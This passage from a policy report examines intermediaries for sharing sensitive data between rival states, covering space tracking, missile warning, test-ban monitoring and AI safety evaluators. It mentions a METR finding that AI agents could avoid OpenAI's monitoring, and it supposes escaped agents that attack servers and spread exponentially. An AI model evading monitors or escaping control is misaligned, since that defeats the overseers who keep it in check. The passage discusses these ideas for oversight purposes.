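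China's aims are less clear and are best inferred from its earlier conduct. It complained to the UN about Starlink and objected to the United States setting the danger threshold alone. It probably sees the group as a chance for an equal say in the rules. The participants in Hawaii, who included American and European officials, expected China to act at the UN on collision avoidance.

The two governments could agree on a data format without settling who sets the threshold. Neither seems likely to support a UN office that holds everyone's orbital data. *Space Safety and Sustainability, Part II* (D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States promote standard warnings that different systems can read, with no central controller. The participants in Hawaii feared that regional centres would otherwise develop with incompatible data and no agreement on how to work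 together.

### A missile-warning centre that never opened

In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and for some minutes treated it as a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Partly to prevent such mistakes, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would work there together and receive information about missile and space launches from both countries' warning systems. Each side would process its data before sharing it, so the other would get the time and area of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction, and where and when it would probably land, but not the underlying satellite or radar measurements.

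The Russian and American militaries had already tried something similar around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would mishandle the date. Officers from both countries worked together at a temporary centre in Colorado so that a false alarm on either side would not cause panic.

The Moscow centre never opened because the governments could not agree on whether Russia would tax the American equipment or who would be liable for any damage. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the project in 2009, but relations later worsened and nothing came of it. The two countries already notified each other of many launches through their nuclear risk reduction centres, so neither suffered an obvious loss during the dispute. This may help explain why a seemingly trivial disagreement over customs duty could hold up a safeguard against nuclear war. The project also had only two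 members, so either could block it.

### The test ban data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, most of which are now working. They record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna collects the measurements, and its analysts list the time and location of each event. Member states can get both the lists and the raw data.

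Each government, not the centre, decides whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so the centre does not have to accuse one of its own members. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

It has done this even though the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission funded by the countries that signed the treaty runs the centre, and no single member can stop it by refusing to settle a tax bill.

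The network also avoids the main problem that faced the Moscow centre, where officers would have handled information from military systems built to detect a nuclear attack. The test ban stations exist to provide shared data, and the treaty lists their locations, so a government reveals little about its own intelligence by passing that data on. Many members also receive measurements they could never have collected themselves, which gives them a reason to keep paying.

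The Vienna centre is weaker evidence for intermediaries than it first appears, because its members agreed to collect data that they could all see, which leaves it little to filter. An AI version might be a network of decoy servers in many countries that records break-in attempts by runaway agents. It could warn of an agent at large without anyone opening a company's files, but it would not show what happens inside a laboratory.

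A state can still withhold the data from stations on its territory. After a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. The organisation could not force Russia to resume, but everyone could see when the stations had stopped.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

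Two American AI companies recently gave outsiders access to unpublished information. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

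OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay a report.

Outsiders with deep access can find things that a company has missed or not mentioned. Earlier in 2026, researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published a report describing several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. The report also disclosed that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A rival government could read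 the report too, but OpenAI had closed that monitoring gap by the time it was published.

The right to redact makes this access possible, but it also makes the result harder to trust. A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph describes how a model works, which a competitor could copy, or a failure that the company would like to hide. An evaluator could help by stating how much the company removed, what kind of material it was, and whether restoring it would change the conclusions.

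Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas these evaluators have access only because the company agreed to it. A company that disliked a report could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, and an evaluator that depends on access for its work knows this.

A further difficulty for the Chinese government is that METR is an American organisation whose staff are subject to American law. Beijing might believe METR's published criticisms, since an evaluator working for American interests would have little reason to invent them, but it would have less reason to believe an all-clear. Chinese companies could admit a Chinese evaluator on similar terms, and the two evaluators could exchange conclusions, but each government would still be relying on people the other could pressure. A mixed team would be more convincing, but neither country's companies seem likely to admit one.

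### The Frontier Model Forum and the AI institutes

The largest American developers also exchange safety data with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and newly discovered capabilities that could be dangerous.

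Like the Space Data Association, the Forum shows that competitors will exchange sensitive information if they limit the topics and the recipients. But no Chinese company belongs to the Forum. Its members are also more willing to talk because they share an interest in keeping foreign states out of their systems. An exchange that included a Chinese laboratory would lack that shared interest.

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. They have tested the same models together to find out why their results differed, for instance when a model answers in different languages. The network works more as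 a forum for comparing methods than as an intermediary, because it has no central office that collects members' secrets.

China is not a member of the network. In early 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and policy institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association gives foreigners a point of contact, but a coalition of research bodies may not be able to obtain a company's incident records or speak for the security services. Singapore may be the easiest place for the two sides to meet, because it belongs to the network and has good relations with the American and Chinese governments. In 2025 it hosted researchers from both countries who drew up a joint list of priorities for AI safety research.

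### Proposals for an AI information-sharing centre

American banks have had an information-sharing centre since 1999. A bank that suffers a cyberattack can report it to the centre, which warns the others without naming the victim. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a similar centre for threats to the security of AI.

Support for the idea extends beyond the government. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and intelligence about threats ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for value for money. The sample is small, and the ranking records opinions about what should work, since such systems for AI have no long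 record to judge.

The proposed centre could speed up direct alerts between the American and Chinese governments, but it would not be an intermediary between them. It is partly meant to defend American laboratories against foreign governments, so giving Beijing access would defeat that purpose. At present, a company might have to work out which official to tell, and that official might then have to find someone who understands the report. A centre with technical staff and an established reporting form could handle both steps before anyone contacted Beijing.

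### Spies, hosts and delay

An intermediary that holds several countries' secrets is a better target than any single contributor. In April 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation was then examining evidence about the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. An AI intermediary could limit what a breach would expose by deleting reports once it had processed them, or by inspecting sensitive records at the company and taking away only its conclusions.

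A host or a powerful member can also take control of the third party from the inside. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. A third party in a neutral country can be compromised too. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments around the world, though the Soviet Union and China never bought them. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and read many of its customers' messages.

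Control can be open, or even unintended. D'Amico and colleagues warn that a civil tracking system tied to one operator's platform or commercial terms would be harder to extend to other countries. SpaceX, the largest satellite operator, has agreed to exchange observations from its Stargaze tracking system for access to the US military's precise catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), which relays a Breaking Defense report. The deal may well improve everyone's warnings, but a Chinese operator in a dispute with Starlink would have more reason to wonder whose data lay behind the warning it received.

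Delay does the most damage when the danger is growing. Suppose an escaped agent doubles the number of servers it occupies every six hours, and an intermediary takes 12 hours to review a report and clear it for release. By then the number has grown by a factor of

2^(12/6) = 4

If a satellite operator had four days' notice, the same 12-hour delay would use up only an eighth of it. An intermediary could forward alerts automatically, but then it could not remove anything from them, so the governments might as well send them to each other directly.

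The governments could still send the intermediary a copy of each alert. It would cause no delay if it didn't deliver the alerts itself, and it could later confirm when each government had written and what the message contained. A digital fingerprint of each message and its time of arrival would be enough to settle a dispute, so the intermediary would not need to read the messages. In 2021, such a record would have shown whether China really emailed the Americans about the Starlink satellites.
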